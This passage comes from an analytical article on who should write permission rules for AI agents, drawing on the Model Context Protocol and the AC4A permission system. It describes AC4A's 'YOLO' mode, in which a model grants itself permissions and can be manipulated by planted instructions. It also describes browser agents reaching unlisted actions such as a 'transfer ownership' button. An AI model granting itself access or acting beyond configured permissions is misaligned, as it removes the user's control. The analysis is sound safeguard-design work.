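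The maintainers' main test for a new label is whether it would change what a client does. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, raised this about an early draft of the comprehensive proposal because he could not tell how its labels would change a client's behavior. The four existing labels pass this test. For example, a client can skip the confirmation for a read-only tool or safely retry a call marked as repeatable. A label for tools that change who owns something would also pass if clients responded by asking the user to confirm the new owner's name.

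The test works better for rules than for records, though. A company may want to count ownership transfers separately even if it treats them like any other write, because the count could later show that they need their own rule.

Meanwhile, a company that controls both the tool and the client can add a private label in a field reserved for extra information. The maintainers recommend trying ideas this way first and returning with evidence from real use. Other companies' clients will ignore the label, so it would help with Maria's in-house tools, but it would help with hand_over only if the supplier and the client's developer both agreed to use it.

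| New category | Time to add it | What applied meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 code, WHO | days to weeks | existing codes |
| COVID-19 code, United States | two months from WHO's meeting | existing codes, with interim guidance |
| Vaping code, United States | six months from WHO's code | existing codes |
| General-purpose models, AI Act | three years from proposal to law | other laws |
| New risk labels, Model Context Protocol | still open after more than eight months | the four existing labels |

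The emergency codes were added quickly partly because a wrong code would not by itself have blocked anyone's treatment. A wrong rule in a permission system can block work or let a harmful action through, so the company has more reason to be careful about who writes the rules.

### Who may write the new rule?

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a permission system that gives four answers to this question. In AC4A, a permission pairs a resource, such as the calendar for June, with an action, such as "read". For each call, the system works out what the agent needs and subtracts what the user has granted:

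Remaining = Need − Have

The call runs only if nothing remains. If the agent wants to read the calendar for June and July but has permission only for June, the remainder is July. The system refuses the call and shows the user what is missing. The agent then responds in one of four modes:

| Mode | What happens after a refusal | Who approves a new permission |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | the agent suggests a way to avoid the resource, or asks how to proceed | nobody, unless the user steps in |
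| Ask | the agent asks the user for the permission | the user |
| Infer | a language model drafts the permission | the user |
| YOLO | a language model drafts and applies the permission, and the agent tries again | nobody |

YOLO, short for "you only live once", is the fastest mode because the agent retries until the model has granted whatever permissions it needs. In effect, this turns a default-deny system into a default-allow one. Sharma and Grossman warn that an attacker could manipulate the model that writes the permissions, for example with instructions planted in a document, and they write that the mode "is not secure at all" beyond keeping a log. They would use it only where checking the log afterwards is enough, or as an experiment to see how often an agent could have continued without the user.

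Infer also relies on a model, but the user has to approve its draft. Approval is a weak safeguard if the user approves nearly everything, as most Claude Code users do. A draft could also cover more than the agent needs, such as the whole year when only July is missing. A company could reduce this risk by having the system reject any draft broader than the remainder.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with a game and a flight booking, but did not measure how often each mode leads to a bad permission.

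Even in the stricter modes, AC4A can grant access to something nobody considered. Its resources form a tree, and a permission for one branch covers everything below it. If a calendar service later adds "working hours" under each day, any agent already allowed to read a day can also read its working hours. Sharma and Grossman present this as an advantage because old permissions keep working. But if the new item is more sensitive than the rest of the branch, existing permissions should not cover it.

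AC4A also treats unforeseen actions differently depending on whether the agent calls an API or uses a browser. For API calls, the application's developer decides what permissions an unlisted call requires, and the paper suggests requiring broad ones so that the system normally blocks the call. In a browser, anything on a web page that the configuration does not mention needs no permission. If a website adds a "transfer ownership" button after the configuration is written, the agent may be able to click it.

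The safest arrangement is for someone other than the agent to put a new rule into force. Similarly, the author of a Model Context Protocol proposal cannot mark it as accepted, because the core maintainers decide and the sponsor records the result. In Maria's office, the agent could draft a rule, Maria could allow one transfer of her own folder, and only an administrator could make a standing rule for everyone.

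### Fast rules and lasting ones

A rule written in a hurry can stay in force after the reason for it has gone. In the NHS listing, SARS still has a code in the block for provisional assignments, although the outbreak ended in 2003. An old permission can do more harm than an old disease code. Permissions in AC4A last until somebody removes them. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user lets an agent change a calendar event, and the agent could then use the same permission to delete another event on that date.

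People find ways around a slow process. EUDA notes that sellers try to make substantial profits in the months before a government can control a new drug. Users of agents can switch off the checks, as many Claude Code users have done.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by making the quick rule temporary. Suppose agents ask for ten legitimate transfers of ownership a day, and refusing each one costs 1. A manager can write a rule in one day but has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. A committee takes 60 days and has a 2% chance. A wrong rule costs 50 a day, and a correct one costs nothing. The expected costs over a year are:

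| Approach | Cost of refusals | Cost of wrong rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's rule, kept all year | 10 | 1,820 | 1,830 |
| Refuse until the committee decides | 600 | 305 | 905 |
| Manager's rule for 60 days, then the committee's | 10 | 604 | 614 |
| Manager's rule for 60 days, then refusal | 3,050 | 300 | 3,350 |

The figures are invented, but they show why somebody needs to act on an expiry date. The temporary rule is the cheapest choice if the committee finishes its work, but the most expensive if everyone forgets and the system goes back to refusing.

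The European drug laws show that officials can work with time limits, though EUDA does not report whether the limits led to better decisions. What happens when a limit expires matters as much as its length. A drug may become legal again when a temporary ban lapses, whereas an agent in a default-deny system loses access when a temporary permission lapses, which is safer but may stop someone's work. A company could therefore let permissions lapse automatically but keep a temporary ban in force until a named person has reviewed it.

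Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that expire after one use, which would prevent the calendar deletion. They have not built this, and they point out that somebody must decide when a permission should expire. Permissions can also overlap, so if Maria's permission for October expires but she has also allowed access to the whole year, the agent can still read October.

The Model Context Protocol now requires each proposal under formal review to name a person who acts for the sponsoring group, tracks the work and records every change of status. It is too early to know whether this speeds up decisions, but marking proposals as dormant at least makes it clear when nobody is backing them. A company could do the same for its temporary rules by recording who wrote each one and who must decide what replaces it. If that person leaves, the company should reassign the rule immediately instead of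 waiting for it to expire.

WHO added its second set of COVID-19 codes because member states asked for them. Agents don't make such requests, so a company has to find missing categories by reviewing the refusals in its log. AC4A's log records which permissions allowed or blocked each access, as well as every permission that someone added or removed. If refusals are as rare as they were for Codex inside OpenAI, one person could read all of them.

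Whoever reviews the refusals should group them by effect rather than by tool name, so that three refusals of hand_over and four of "change owner" count as seven refused transfers. The company can then use the maintainers' test to help decide whether transfers need a category. If it would treat them the same way as other unclassified actions, it can leave the default in place and keep counting. If it would allow transfers that the user had requested by name and refuse the rest, it needs a new rule, which it can first try on the old refusals.
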